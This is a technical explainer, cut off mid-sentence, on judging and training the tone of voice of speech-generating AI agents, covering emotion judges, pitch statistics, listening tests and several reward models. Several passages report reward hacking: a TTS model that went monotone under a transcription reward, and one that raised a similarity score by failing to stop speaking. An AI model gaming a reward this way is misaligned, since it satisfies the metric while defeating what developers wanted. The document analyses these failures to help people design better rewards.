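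Many models that a developer might use as raters have the weakness this test is meant to find. Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, gave four models recordings in which the words suggested one emotion and the voice another. The models relied mainly on the words. A rater that does this could label a cheerfully spoken "I'm so sorry" as sad and approve it.

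Developers should therefore test an automatic judge on recordings whose words and tone conflict before relying on it. *Processing of Spoken Emotions in Schizophrenia* describes a hearing and emotion test that offers a useful model. An actress recorded sentences with angry, happy, sad and neutral meanings in those same four tones. Listeners rate the emotion of the words alone, of the voice alone and of the sentence as a whole. If a judge can't rate the voice separately from the words, it isn't ready to check delivery.

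*TELEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese spoken dialogue, uses an emotion classifier to compare the voice of a reply with emotions that human annotators considered suitable. The benchmark usually removes "neutral" from the list of acceptable emotions unless it is the annotators' dominant answer. Otherwise an agent with a flat voice could score well on replies that called for warmth.

### Measuring the spread of pitch

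A narrower range of pitch is one of the easiest signs of a flattened voice to measure. A pitch tracker estimates the fundamental frequency, written $F_0$, many times a second. The developer can then calculate the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$\text{CV} = \frac{\operatorname{std}(F_0)}{\operatorname{mean}(F_0)}$$

Suppose the pitch at three points in a sentence is 160, 200 and 240 Hz before training, and 190, 200 and 210 Hz afterwards. The mean is 200 Hz both times, but the standard deviation falls from about 32.7 to 8.2 Hz, and the coefficient of variation from 0.16 to 0.04. A real recording would give hundreds of measurements, and the developer should leave out silences and consonants that have no pitch.

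The comparison works best sentence by sentence, because questions and statements naturally have different melodies. Pitch trackers sometimes report double or half the true frequency, and a few such errors can make a monotone voice look lively. A gentle condolence may naturally have a narrow pitch spread, so a drop in spread is most worrying if it affects cheerful and sad replies alike. Pitch measurements also don't capture pace, loudness or pauses, and an agent could keep its full pitch range while putting the rises in the wrong places.

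### Running a blind listening test

In a blind test, listeners hear two recordings of the same reply in random order, without knowing which version of the agent produced each. They choose the better one or say that they have no preference. If they are asked which recording sounds more natural, they may choose a pleasant voice whose tone is wrong for the conversation. A test for this mismatch should therefore include the conversation and ask which recording suits it better.

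Listeners may also choose a recording simply because it is easier to understand. *EmphTTS* (Li, Silas and colleagues, 2026) compared how well TTS systems stress a chosen word, and controlled for this by keeping only pairs in which both recordings had the same WER. It also discarded the answers of listeners who failed attention checks.

Li and colleagues' results show why a listening test is useful. An automatic detector scored emphasis at 0.75 for their system and 0.63 for a competing system, Qwen3-TTS. But listeners had almost no preference, choosing Li and colleagues' system in 45.7% of trials and Qwen3-TTS in 44.8%.

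Smaller differences between two versions take more votes to detect. If 60 out of 100 independent votes favour one version, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the true preference could be close to even. Votes from the same listener or about the same sentence tend to agree, which makes the real margin wider.

### How a transcription reward flattened a Korean voice

In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) used pitch measurements and blind listening to study the effects of a reward for accurate transcription. They trained a Korean text-to-speech program, not a dialogue agent. The program reads out the text it receives, so training could change how it spoke but not what it was supposed to say.

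They started from Llasa-1B, an open TTS model, and trained it on about 36,000 hours of Korean speech. They then used 18 hours of one woman's side of customer-service conversations to give it a more natural conversational style. Both GRPO and DPO started from this model.

The GRPO reward combined the character error rate $c$ of a transcript with $\ell$, the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is high when a model finds the tokens surprising. Shin and colleagues converted each measure into a score between 0 and 1 and took a weighted harmonic mean:

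$$U_c = 1-\tanh(\tau_c c), \qquad U_\ell = e^{-\ell/\tau_\ell}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_\ell}$$

The constants $\tau_c$ and $\tau_\ell$ set how quickly each score falls. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two scores, so the lower score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary weighted average. If $U_c$ is 0.9 and $U_\ell$ is 0.5, for example, the reward is 0.68 instead of 0.74.

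It isn't clear which model supplied the likelihood. The method section refers to generated tokens and "acoustic likelihood", which suggests the TTS model, but the conclusion mentions Whisper, the ASR model. If it was the TTS model, the reward directly favoured that model's most predictable speech, which might flatten a voice even without the CER term. If it was Whisper, both terms favoured speech that Whisper could transcribe easily.

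To compare the voices, 27 listeners heard pairs of anonymous recordings and chose the one with more natural pitch and flow. Shin and colleagues turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the expected share of wins for system A against system B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_B-E_A)/400}}$$

where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are their ratings and a tie counts as half a win. The last column below applies this formula to the published ratings.

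| Version | CER | Elo | Expected wins for the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90% | 1150.1 | |
| GRPO on CER and likelihood | 2.20% | 753.7 | 91% |
| GRPO with speaker similarity added | 42.63% | 878.7 | 83% |
| DPO, round one | 5.80% | 1096.5 | 58% |
| DPO, round two | 3.60% | 1190.1 | 44% |
| DPO, round three | 3.30% | 1064.2 | 62% |

GRPO reduced the errors that the reward penalized by about seven per thousand characters, giving the lowest character error rate (CER) of any system in the comparison. It also gave the lowest Elo rating, below three commercial TTS services that the starting model had beaten. Pitch varied less, and Shin and colleagues describe the result as close to monotone. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, even such small differences in recognition can strongly influence training.

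#### Adding speaker similarity

Shin and colleagues then tried to fix the monotone voice by adding a reward for sounding like the target speaker. The similarity score rose, but CER jumped to 42.63%. The model often failed to stop after speaking the text, which produced very long recordings. Shin and colleagues interpret this as partial reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted.

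Listeners nevertheless rated this version above the one trained only on CER and likelihood, with an expected win rate of about 67%. They were asked about pitch and flow, so they may have overlooked errors that would make the system useless in a real call. Developers need to check both accuracy and delivery, because either one can look acceptable when the other is very poor.

Speaker similarity was a poor choice for the fix because it measures whether two recordings sound like the same person, and a person's voice is recognizable whether they sound bored or delighted.

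#### Asking people which recording they prefer

The other remedy used human preferences. In each of three rounds, the current model produced recordings, people compared them, and DPO trained the model on 200 new preference pairs. The model from the previous round served as both the starting point and the fixed reference. If each recording lasts ten seconds, listening to 200 pairs takes only a little over an hour.

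Round two produced the highest Elo rating, 1190, with a CER of 3.60%, but rounds one and three stayed below the starting model's 1150. Shin and colleagues describe round one's 1096.5 as a rise, which is true only relative to the GRPO models. They suggest that later rounds helped less because the model's recordings had become more alike, so it could learn less from each pair.

All three DPO versions did much better with listeners than GRPO. They started from the original model, though, so the experiment shows that preference training can avoid the collapse but doesn't test whether it can repair a voice that is already monotone. A developer whose model has become monotone may do better to return to an earlier checkpoint.

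#### How far the result goes

The test set had 50 prompts, all from customer-service conversations, and the listeners cast 596 votes. Shin and colleagues don't report confidence intervals, but if the votes were spread evenly over the nine rated systems, each system would have been in about 132 comparisons. A rough calculation then gives each rating a standard error of about 30 points. The 396-point fall after GRPO is far larger than that, but the 40-point gain in round two could be due to chance.

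The reward mixed two terms, and no version was trained on CER alone, so the study can't separate their effects. The two training methods also differed in data as well as rewards, with GRPO using 1.6 million text prompts and DPO using 600 preference pairs. The paper doesn't give the strength of GRPO's drift penalty, and a stronger one might have preserved more of the original voice.

The result applies most directly to the part of an agent that produces speech, such as the Talker in Qwen2.5-Omni, whose developers also ranked recordings partly by WER. It applies less to rewards computed from the agent's own text. Shin and colleagues asked listeners about naturalness without a conversation, so the listeners couldn't judge whether the voice suited what a user had just said.

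### A second test with a smaller effect

*RLAIF-SPA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison because one version had WER as its only reward. The study used GRPO to train MiniCPM-o 2.6, a model that can produce speech, on 1,000 sentences from audiobook recordings. The full reward also checked whether the model's speech matched target labels for structure, emotion, speed and tone. GPT-4o chose the labels from the text, and Qwen2-Audio judged the match.

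At least 20 listeners rated each of 50 samples for overall quality and for how closely its emotion matched a reference recording. The three test sets were LibriSpeech (audiobooks), MELD (dialogue from *Friends*) and ESD (emotional Mandarin speech).

| Test set and measure | Before training | WER reward only | WER and label rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech: emotion rating | 5.33 | 5.31 | 6.53 |
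| LibriSpeech: quality rating | 5.59 | 5.78 | 7.23 |
| LibriSpeech: WER | 8.89% | 8.08% | 5.80% |
| MELD: emotion rating | 5.90 | 5.52 | 6.30 |
| MELD: quality rating | 5.46 | 6.17 | 6.73 |
| MELD: WER | 17.32% | 18.90% | 8.92% |
| ESD: emotion rating | 6.05 | 5.66 | 6.29 |
| ESD: quality rating | 5.89 | 5.96 | 6.50 |
| ESD: WER | 3.75% | 3.83% | 3.68% |

With the WER reward alone, the emotion rating barely changed on audiobooks and fell by almost 0.4 points on the other two sets. The confidence intervals before and after training overlap on all three sets, so the falls may be due to chance. Quality ratings rose on every set, most clearly on MELD. A developer who asked listeners only about overall quality would have concluded that the voice had improved, even though its emotion may have become slightly less accurate.

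There was no collapse like the one in the Korean experiment, possibly because this training was much lighter. The WER reward hardly reduced WER, and raised it slightly on two of the three sets, so it may not have changed the model much. Another possible reason is the likelihood term in Shin and colleagues' reward. Together, the two studies suggest that a transcription reward does little to protect expression, but that the damage varies greatly with the training recipe.

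Adding the label reward raised the emotion rating on all three sets. However, GPT-4o inferred the labels from single sentences. That works for reading aloud, but in a dialogue the right tone for "So it's on Friday" depends on the news that came before it, so a dialogue agent would need labels that take the conversation into account.

*VoiceTTA* (2026), a study of TTS that imitates a reference voice, reports a similar result. Of the seven combinations of rewards it compares, intelligibility alone gave the lowest WER, 3.10%, but also the lowest similarity to the reference, 0.43. Rewards for variation in pitch or loudness gave similarities of 0.51 to 0.55, even without a reward for similarity. The comparison doesn't include a score from before training, so it can't show whether the intelligibility reward made the imitation worse or failed to improve it.

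### When the speech departs from the text

In the cases so far, the agent spoke roughly the words that the judge read, but an end-to-end model's speech can also differ from the text it generates. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) had pairs of voice models talk to each other and found a severe case of this mismatch. Their judge scored the text that each model generated alongside its speech, without using ASR.

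In roughly 5% of the sessions with Raon-SpeechChat, the model's text was coherent but its audio was fluent nonsense about something else. Its conversation partner, another model, received only the audio and responded to that. A judge reading the text could therefore have marked Raon's replies as sensible and its partner's as odd. Kim and colleagues attribute the fault to the stage that turns the model's output into speech tokens. The other two models in the study didn't have this problem.

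A separate check compared Raon's audio with its text. Whisper transcribed the audio, and a program calculated the share of longer words in the text that also appeared in the transcript. If the share was below 0.2 in the first 30 seconds, or below 0.25 over the full session, the conversation was recorded again.

Thresholds this low catch speech about the wrong subject but miss individual wrong words. If an agent writes "fifteen milligrams" and says "fifty", nearly all the other words still match. *TELEVAL* uses a finer measure, one minus the WER or CER between the written reply and a transcript of the spoken one. But a single wrong number in a long reply still barely changes the score, so a developer should compare numbers, names and negations separately. Some differences will be ASR errors, which a person can identify by listening.

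The same check should also be run during training if the reward uses the agent's own text. Without it, GRPO may reinforce the speech tokens that produced a garbled reply. The check does not detect an unsuitable tone of voice, however, so a condolence spoken cheerfully would still pass.

### Written-style phrasing, a fault that text reveals

A reply phrased like written text will sound unnatural in any tone of voice. A judge that reads only the transcript can detect this fault, but not a badly chosen tone.

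*Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* tests this in Japanese, whose written and spoken forms differ sharply. Natural spoken Japanese needs polite verb endings, simpler sentences and sentence-ending particles that signal the speaker's intent. On the study's five-point scale, an accurate answer gets a 3 if it is in written style, a 4 if it is in natural spoken Japanese, and a 5 if it is also especially easy to follow by ear.

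The preference training combined DPO with ordinary imitation of the preferred replies. The untrained model averaged 2.91. An instruction to speak conversationally raised the average only to 2.94, and preference training without the instruction raised it to 2.97. Using both raised it to 3.44.

Simple counts also showed the change. The average reply shrank from 326 words to 78, and the share of characters that a voice can't pronounce, such as formatting symbols, fell from 13.46% to 3.24%. But the instruction alone had already cut replies to 66 words and unpronounceable characters to 3.69%, with almost no gain in the judge's score. The developers suggest that prompting alone may have made answers too short. Such counts help find lists and symbols, but a low word count doesn't necessarily mean a good reply.

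While the score on the spoken test improved, the score on the original written-style version fell slightly, from 3.97 to 3.78. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the spoken test has only 34 items and a single text judge. A native speaker listened to synthetic versions of the reference answers and corrected them where necessary, but the reported scores for the models' own replies are based on text.

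## Building a reward that hears the voice

A reward for tone has to depend on how both the user and the agent sound. Developers have built such rewards in three ways. Some describe both voices in text and have a text judge score the description, some have a general-purpose audio model score the recordings, and others train a model specifically to score spoken replies.

Two studies compared these designs. Yang and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between judges' scores and those of human experts. This correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Lu and colleagues used their test of choosing between a human recording and its synthetic copy.

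| Design | Cost | Correlation with experts | Choosing the human recording | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description and text judge | Labelled recordings to train classifiers, then several models for every reply | 0.723 | 55.4% | Loses whatever the description omits |
| General audio model | A prompt and one call for every reply | 0.618 (gpt-audio) | 51.1% (GPT-4o Audio) to 72.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Infers the tone from the words |
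| Dedicated reward model | Thousands of scored or paired recordings, then one model for every reply | No figure | 96.6% | Learns shortcuts from its training pairs |

The text description did better than a general model in the first test and little better than guessing in the second. Lu and colleagues' version had no specially trained classifiers, but the tasks also differed. A label such as "calm" can show whether a reply suits an upset user, yet it may fit a recording and its synthetic copy equally well. A developer therefore can't choose a design from one accuracy figure without checking what the test measured.

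### General audio models that infer tone from the words

A general audio model is the easiest judge to try, because it needs no training data. In Yang and colleagues' test, gpt-audio did best on age, with a correlation of 0.682, and worst on sarcasm, with 0.541. Its written reasoning showed that this was because it inferred a plausible situation from the words and scored the reply for that situation, often ignoring the tone of voice or describing one that wasn't there.

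A judge with this habit is partly a text judge, so GRPO would reinforce sympathetic wording and leave the delivery to chance.

*GSRM* (Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Shen and colleagues gave the model five example recordings with human ratings and asked it to rate how human other voices sounded. Its correlation with human ratings was −0.05 on one set of dialogues and 0.14 on another. When they replaced the audio with written measurements of pitch, loudness and duration, the correlations rose to 0.13 and 0.19. They conclude that Gemini's main difficulty is extracting vocal detail from sound, not reasoning about it. But both correlations were still very low, so the measurements solved only a small part of the problem.

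The weakness also depends on the cue. When Ji and colleagues tested GPT-4o-audio on dialogues with known scores, it gave the right score in 94.5% of those about speaking speed but only 58.5% of those about emotion. A judge that passes a test on speed may therefore be unsuitable for rewarding sympathy.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Developers should test whichever model they plan to use, because a later one is not necessarily reliable. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the judge in the SteerDuplex study, still often disagreed with human labels when it had no reference recording. Averaging several scores from a judge reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a consistent tendency to infer tone from words.

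### How ParaS2S turns two voices into a score

Yang and colleagues designed their judge to keep the words and the voice separate until the last step. They began with captioners, models that label a voice as angry or sarcastic, for example.

#### Captioners trained on identical words

Like a general audio model, a captioner can learn to rely on the words instead of the voice. If most of the sad recordings in its training data are about funerals, it can label them correctly by recognising the word "funeral". Yang and colleagues used TTS and voice conversion to produce the same sentences in different styles, and they call training on this data PolyTone. When a sentence occurs once in a happy voice and once in an angry one, a captioner can be right at most half the time from the words alone, and has to use the voice to do better.

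They prepared 10,000 recordings for each of four cues: emotion, sarcasm, age and gender. For comparison, they also trained captioners on similar data in which every sentence was different. PolyTone raised the judge's correlation with experts from 0.645 to 0.684 on emotion and from 0.669 to 0.703 on sarcasm. The correlations for age and gender barely changed, probably because a child's voice is easy to recognise whatever the child says.

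Without PolyTone, the judge's average correlation was 0.701, compared with 0.618 for gpt-audio. Adding PolyTone raised it by only 0.022, so most of the improvement over gpt-audio came from other parts of the design, such as the separate treatment of words and voice.

#### Separate descriptions and a text judge

For each exchange, the pipeline collects four pieces of text:

- Whisper transcribes the user and the agent, which gives two transcripts, $c_{\text{user}}$ and $c_{\text{agent}}$.
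- The captioners label the user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender, which together form $v_{\text{user}}$.
- AudioReasoner, an audio model that reasons in steps, describes the agent's tone in free text, $v_{\text{agent}}$. Its prompt tells it to ignore the words.

A text model, GPT-4.1, then gives the reply a score from 1 to 5:

$$s=\text{LLM}(c_{\text{user}},\,v_{\text{user}},\,c_{\text{agent}},\,v_{\text{agent}},\,g)$$

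Here $g$ is a scoring guideline that human experts wrote. An auditor can read every input to the final score, which makes errors easier to trace than in a model that maps sound directly to a number. If the judge scores a cheerful reply to an angry user highly, the auditor can check whether the captioner missed the anger, AudioReasoner missed the cheerfulness, or the text model ignored both.

Yang and colleagues tested several versions against expert scores for replies to 200 prompts per cue. Three experts scored each reply.

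| User's style | Agent's voice | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | No description | 0.757 |
| True labels | Emotion label | 0.731 |
| True labels | Tone description | 0.776 |
| True labels | Emotion label and tone description | 0.743 |
| Predicted labels, with PolyTone | Tone description | 0.723 |
| Predicted labels, without PolyTone | Tone description | 0.701 |

The judge performed worse with an emotion label for the agent's voice than with no description. Yang and colleagues suggest that the label adds noise because qualities such as "reassuring" and "apologetic" don't fit categories such as happy and sad. Free text works better because it can describe those qualities.

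With no information about the agent's voice (first row), the judge already had a correlation of 0.757, and describing the voice raised it by only 0.019, to 0.776. Most of the agreement came from knowing how the user sounded and what the agent said. The sample also included deliberately bad replies, some with tone-deaf wording that a text model can easily recognise. The correlation of 0.776 is therefore good evidence that the judge can assess the choice of words for a given user, but much weaker evidence that it can assess delivery.

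Another part of the study isolates delivery better, because four TTS systems spoke the same replies and only the voices differed. The judge ranked the systems in the same order as the experts did, so it picked up some of the difference. But its average scores spanned only about a fifth of a point (4.46 to 4.65), while the experts' spanned half a point (3.97 to 4.47). A reward that gives only whole numbers could easily miss such a gap between two individual replies.

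The judge also scored end-to-end agents too high on emotion. It gave three of them averages of 3.5 to 3.7, while the experts gave them 2.4 to 2.7. The overall rankings still nearly matched, so a developer who checked only the rankings would miss an error of about a point.

The agreement may be higher in this test than it would be in use, because Yang and colleagues dropped replies on which all three experts disagreed and used synthetic voices for the users. The captioners were also trained on synthetic speech, so a developer should check them on real users before relying on their labels.

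#### A faster copy of the judge

A faster reward model replaced the pipeline during training. To build it, Yang and colleagues had a partly trained agent produce 32 replies to each of up to 10,000 prompts, and the pipeline scored every reply. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni to predict the score as a single digit from the user's recording, the agent's recording and the guideline.

This way, the slow pipeline has to run only once. At 256 scores per GRPO update, 320,000 pipeline scores would last for only 1,250 updates, but the finished reward model can score as many replies as training requires.

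A reward model trained to copy the pipeline can also reproduce its errors and make new ones. The reward model started as a general audio model, and such models tend to infer tone from words. Yang and colleagues report the pipeline's correlation with experts but not the reward model's. Developers should test the reward model separately, since it is used to train the agent.

The paper is inconsistent about the labels behind those 320,000 scores. According to the main text, the pipeline used predicted labels for the user's style, but the appendix formula uses the labels from the scripts. Script labels would be better where they exist, because they keep the captioners' mistakes out of the reward model's training data.

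### What the ParaS2S reward taught Kimi-Audio

Yang and colleagues first trained Kimi-Audio on demonstrations. A language model wrote a suitable reply and tone for each prompt, and a TTS program generated ten recordings of it. They discarded recordings with too many word errors and chose expressive ones by hand. This produced about 100 hours of paired speech.

GRPO then used as many as 100,000 spoken prompts. It needed no style labels at this stage, because the reward model worked from the recordings. Groups of eight replies worked much better than groups of two, in which both replies often got the same score.

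Without the drift penalty, the agent's results on VoiceBench, a test of general ability, fell sharply. With too large a penalty, the agent learned less about tone. Yang and colleagues settled on a weight of 0.2.

The table compares the benchmark's automatic judge with human raters. The human recordings are the ones from IEMOCAP and MELD.

| Test | Scored by | Original | After demonstrations | After GRPO |
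|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Automatic judge | 2.35 | 3.96 | 4.38 |
| Overall | People | 2.70 | 4.00 | 4.30 |
| Sarcasm pairs | Automatic judge | 2.67 | 4.29 | 4.54 |
| Sarcasm pairs | People | 2.91 | 4.13 | 4.42 |
| Human recordings | Automatic judge | 1.27 | 3.71 | 4.16 |
| Human recordings | People | 2.25 | 3.81 | 4.10 |

The automatic scores alone would be weak evidence of improvement, because the benchmark judge and the reward come from almost the same pipeline. According to the main text, they differ only in whether the user's style labels are true or predicted. If AudioReasoner mislabeled breathy voices as empathetic, GRPO would train the agent to sound breathy, and the benchmark score would rise.

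The ten human raters, who had not seen the guideline, provided an independent check by scoring replies to 30 prompts per category. GRPO's gain over demonstrations was 0.31 points by their ratings and 0.43 by the automatic judge's, so they confirmed most of the gain, including on sarcasm. The judge's scores overstated the total improvement on human recordings, mainly because they were about a point lower than the raters' for the original model.

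With the reward, the agent also needed fewer demonstrations. An agent trained on 20 hours of demonstrations and then with GRPO scored higher on the benchmark than one trained on all 100 hours without GRPO.

The raters gave one score for the whole reply, so the gain could have come from better words, a better voice or both. Without a GRPO run on a transcript-based reward for comparison, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement depended on judging the agent's voice.

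### SDiaReward and the problem of synthetic speech

Lu and colleagues' SDiaReward goes directly from sound to a score. It is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni with an added layer that converts the model's internal representation of a whole dialogue into one number, $r$. The main part of its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(d^+)-r(d^-)\big)\right]$$

where $d^+$ is the preferred dialogue in a pair, $d^-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as in DPO. The loss falls as the preferred dialogue's score rises above the other one. A smaller term keeps the scores close to zero overall.

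Of the 11,630 training pairs, 2,250 compare written-style and spoken-style wording. The other 9,380 compare a human dialogue with a synthetic copy of it. The human speech came from YouTube conversations, scenes from *Friends* and studio recordings of scripted dialogues. SoulX-Podcast, a TTS system for dialogue, made the copies by imitating the speakers.

Training raised how often the model chose the human recording from 51.9% (Qwen2.5-Omni) to 96.6% (SDiaReward). But the human recording was always the right answer, so a model that detected synthetic speech and ignored everything else could get a perfect score.

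#### The controls

Lu and colleagues tried to rule this out with three TTS systems they hadn't used in training. They also tested a deepfake detector, a model built to recognise synthetic speech. The last column gives SDiaReward's average score for the synthetic recordings.

| TTS system | SDiaReward chose the human | Detector chose the human | Average score for synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
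| OpenAI TTS | 98.3% | 89.9% | −0.62 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 95.3% | 38.6% | −0.04 |
| FireRedTTS-2 | 90.9% | 94.5% | 0.29 |

The results show that SDiaReward didn't merely memorise the flaws of SoulX-Podcast and doesn't rely on the same cues as this detector. Lu and colleagues also point out that SDiaReward gave the highest score of the three to FireRedTTS-2, which uses the earlier dialogue when generating speech. The detector recognised this system's speech as synthetic most easily, so the high score from SDiaReward is some evidence that it rewards more than the absence of synthetic flaws.

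The controls are inconclusive because each pair still contains one human and one synthetic recording. SDiaReward could simply be better at telling the two apart than the detector it was compared with.

The human ratings are another reason for caution. In a blind test on 20 randomly chosen pairs, annotators agreed with the "human is better" label 76.7% of the time on average, with a standard error of 9.5 points. A model that scores the human recording higher in nearly every pair may therefore be using differences that people don't hear or don't mind. SDiaReward also missed differences that people noticed, since annotators agreed with the label 93.3% of the time on 15 pairs that it got wrong.

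#### What this means for training an agent

All the replies in a GRPO group come from the same agent, so they are all synthetic. SDiaReward's main accuracy figure is weak evidence of whether it can rank them by how well their delivery fits the conversation. If SDiaReward favours traces of a human recording, such as room noise, the agent could learn to produce those instead of a better tone. Lu and colleagues warn that training could exploit sensitivity to recording conditions. They leave using SDiaReward as a training reward to future work.

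Its scores also aren't comparable across types of recording. Human speech from YouTube scored around 0.8, but the median for human speech in the scripted studio dialogues was about −0.24. A developer therefore shouldn't use a fixed cutoff to accept or reject recordings. GRPO is less affected because it compares replies to the same prompt.

Lu and colleagues cut or padded the audio to 30 seconds, although the dialogues in their dataset average 40 seconds. If the code cuts the end of a long dialogue, it removes the reply that the model is supposed to judge.

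A more direct test of delivery would compare two recordings of the same reply, one in a suitable tone and one in an unsuitable tone. Both would be human or both would come from the same TTS system, so detecting synthetic speech would not help tell them apart.

### WavReward and SageLM

WavReward is trained on ChatReward-30K, a dataset of 30,000 spoken exchanges with several replies to each user, including some with deliberately unsuitable delivery. A reply with the wrong content gets 1, one with good content but the wrong delivery gets 3, and one that gets both right gets 5. If a user asks for some US history in a happy voice and the agent gives it in an angry one, the reply gets 3. GPT-4 wrote the dialogues, TTS systems spoke them, and five human experts checked and adjusted the results.

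Ji and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni to write out its reasoning and then give a score. They used a method like GRPO, with a reward that depends on the distance between the predicted score $p$ and the correct score $g$:

$$R=10\exp\left(-\frac{(p-g)^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

The constant $w$ controls how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. If $w$ were 1, a correct score would earn 10, a score one point off would earn about 6.1, and a score two points off would earn about 1.4. A score of 5 for a reply that should get a 1 would earn almost nothing.

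The judge's accuracy rose from 55.1% to 91.5% on the test portion of the dataset. On 120 recorded conversations between people and existing agents, it was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 57.6% for GPT-4o-audio. A version without reasoning was right only 59.1% of the time on those conversations, so reasoning seems to matter most for unfamiliar material.

On the test portion, WavReward was right 97.5% of the time when users asked for a particular emotion, but 74.3% of the time when the agent had to work out a suitable tone for itself. The second figure was its weakest result and is the most relevant to sarcasm and distress. GPT-4 wrote separate texts for the good reply and the reply with the wrong delivery, so the wording may sometimes have revealed which was which, and a stricter test would have used the same words for both.

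By default, the three-level scale gives a 3 to both a slightly flat condolence and a cheerful one, although the cheerful one is much worse. A developer who wants the agent to learn to avoid serious mistakes first would need a finer scale for delivery.

SageLM is another dedicated judge, designed to rate several aspects of speech and explain its ratings. In Lu and colleagues' comparison of human and synthetic speech, it chose the human recording 50.8% of the time, no better than guessing. They suggest that this is because SageLM focuses on the quality of single turns, while their test uses whole dialogues. Special training for judging speech therefore doesn't guarantee success on a different question about speech, though SageLM may still be good at its intended task.

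### GSRM and ratings of how human a voice sounds

Shen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built GSRM to rate how human an agent sounds and to explain the rating. They collected about 31,000 ratings from trained listeners, who also scored qualities such as intonation, pacing and whether the expression suited the conversation.

To prepare the training data, Shen and colleagues used signal processing to find the vowels in each recording and measure their pitch, loudness and duration. GPT-4o turned the measurements into written comments. For the sentence "I'm all ears", for example, it wrote that the pitch hardly varies in "all" and that this may sound flat. GPT-4o then wrote an explanation linking the comments to the human ratings. Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-Omni to produce the comments, the explanation and the scores from the audio alone.

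An auditor can read these explanations, but they may not give the real reason for a score. GPT-4o had the human ratings when it wrote the examples, so it could have found a plausible reason for any number. The evidence that the measurements helped is stronger. When Shen and colleagues left the pitch measurements out of the training data, the correlation with human ratings fell by more than 0.12.

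#### How accurate GSRM is

GSRM's correlation with average human ratings was 0.401 on dialogues like those in its training data and 0.465 on dialogues from a different system. Shen and colleagues compare this with 0.53, the correlation between the averages of two halves of the raters, and treat 0.53 as an upper limit. The real limit is probably higher, because the average of all the raters is more reliable than the average of half of them. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction for this, puts the reliability of the full average at

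$$\frac{2\times0.53}{1+0.53}\approx0.69$$

A perfect predictor of the raters' underlying opinion could then reach a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.69}\approx0.83$. GSRM was the study's best judge on the unfamiliar system, but comparing it with 0.53 understates how much it could improve.

The study also shows why a developer shouldn't choose a reward by its average error. Let $V$ be the variance of the human ratings. A judge whose correlation with them is $\rho$ must have a mean squared error of at least $(1-\rho^2)V$. One simpler model in the study had a correlation of 0.384 and an error of 0.228, so

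$$V\le\frac{0.228}{1-0.384^2}\approx0.267$$

A judge that gave every recording the average rating would have an error of $V$, which is at most 0.267, while GSRM's error on the same dialogues was 0.332. The constant judge would therefore look more accurate, but it would be useless as a reward because GRPO would compute an advantage of zero for every reply. Before training, a developer should sample groups of replies from the agent and check that the reward's scores vary within each group.

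#### Training an agent with GSRM

Shen and colleagues used GSRM to train one of Meta's own speech models on 9,200 spoken prompts. They extended GSRM to also score the transcript's content, so the reward covered both words and voice. Human listeners found the trained model more natural in 82% of comparisons and the original more natural in 12%, with ties in the rest. The trained model also won on tone, by 74% to 18%.

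This is stronger evidence of a better voice than Yang and colleagues' overall ratings, because listeners compared tone, pacing and intonation separately. It doesn't show whether the agent got better at responding to an upset or sarcastic user. The study also has no version trained on the transcript scores alone.

GSRM's success suggests that a reward can be useful even if it often disagrees with people about individual recordings. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of replies, but consistent errors, such as mistaking sympathetic words for a sympathetic voice, push the agent in the same direction every time.

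### An acceptance test for the reward

A reward can correlate with human scores even if it doesn't measure tone, so before using one to train tone, a developer should check that its ranking of replies changes when only the tone changes.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two recordings of the same sentence, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the replies that suit them. A reward $R$ passes if

$$R(x_1,y_1)>R(x_1,y_2)\quad\text{and}\quad R(x_2,y_2)>R(x_2,y_1)$$

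Both conditions are necessary. The invented scores below show a reward that responds to sarcasm but still fails:

| Reply | User is sincere | User is sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks the user | 5 | 4 |
| Apologises and asks what was missing | 1 | 3 |

When the user is sarcastic, the reward lowers the score for thanks and raises the score for an apology. Thanks still scores higher than an apology for this user, so training would teach the agent to thank everyone, even though the score $D$ from the tests of agents would be 1.5, which looks encouraging.

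A transcript-based reward always fails this test because it ranks the replies the same way both times. A reward that ranked the replies at random would pass 25% of the time. A pass rate of 30% would therefore be poor, even though every transcript-based reward scores lower.

#### Testing the agent's delivery

In the test above, the replies can differ in wording, so a reward could pass by detecting the user's tone and ignoring the agent's. A second version keeps all the words the same. The user says "I just got a call from my boss" in a delighted or tearful voice, and the agent answers "Tell me what happened" in a bright or gentle one. The reward should score the bright reply higher for the delighted user and the gentle reply higher for the tearful one.

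Both versions of the reply should come from the same synthetic voice, at the same volume and with equally clear pronunciation. A reward that favours cheerful speech, clean audio or human recordings will then score the same version higher for both users and fail.

As in the tests of agents, people should check the recordings blind, and the developer should keep only the items on which most of them agree. The developer should also report a separate pass rate for each cue, because a reward that works for age may fail for sarcasm.

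#### Ties and sample size

Ties count as failures, since tied replies give GRPO nothing to learn from. They will be common if the reward gives only whole numbers. A reward model that writes a single digit, like Yang and colleagues', also assigns a probability to each possible digit, so the developer can use the average instead:

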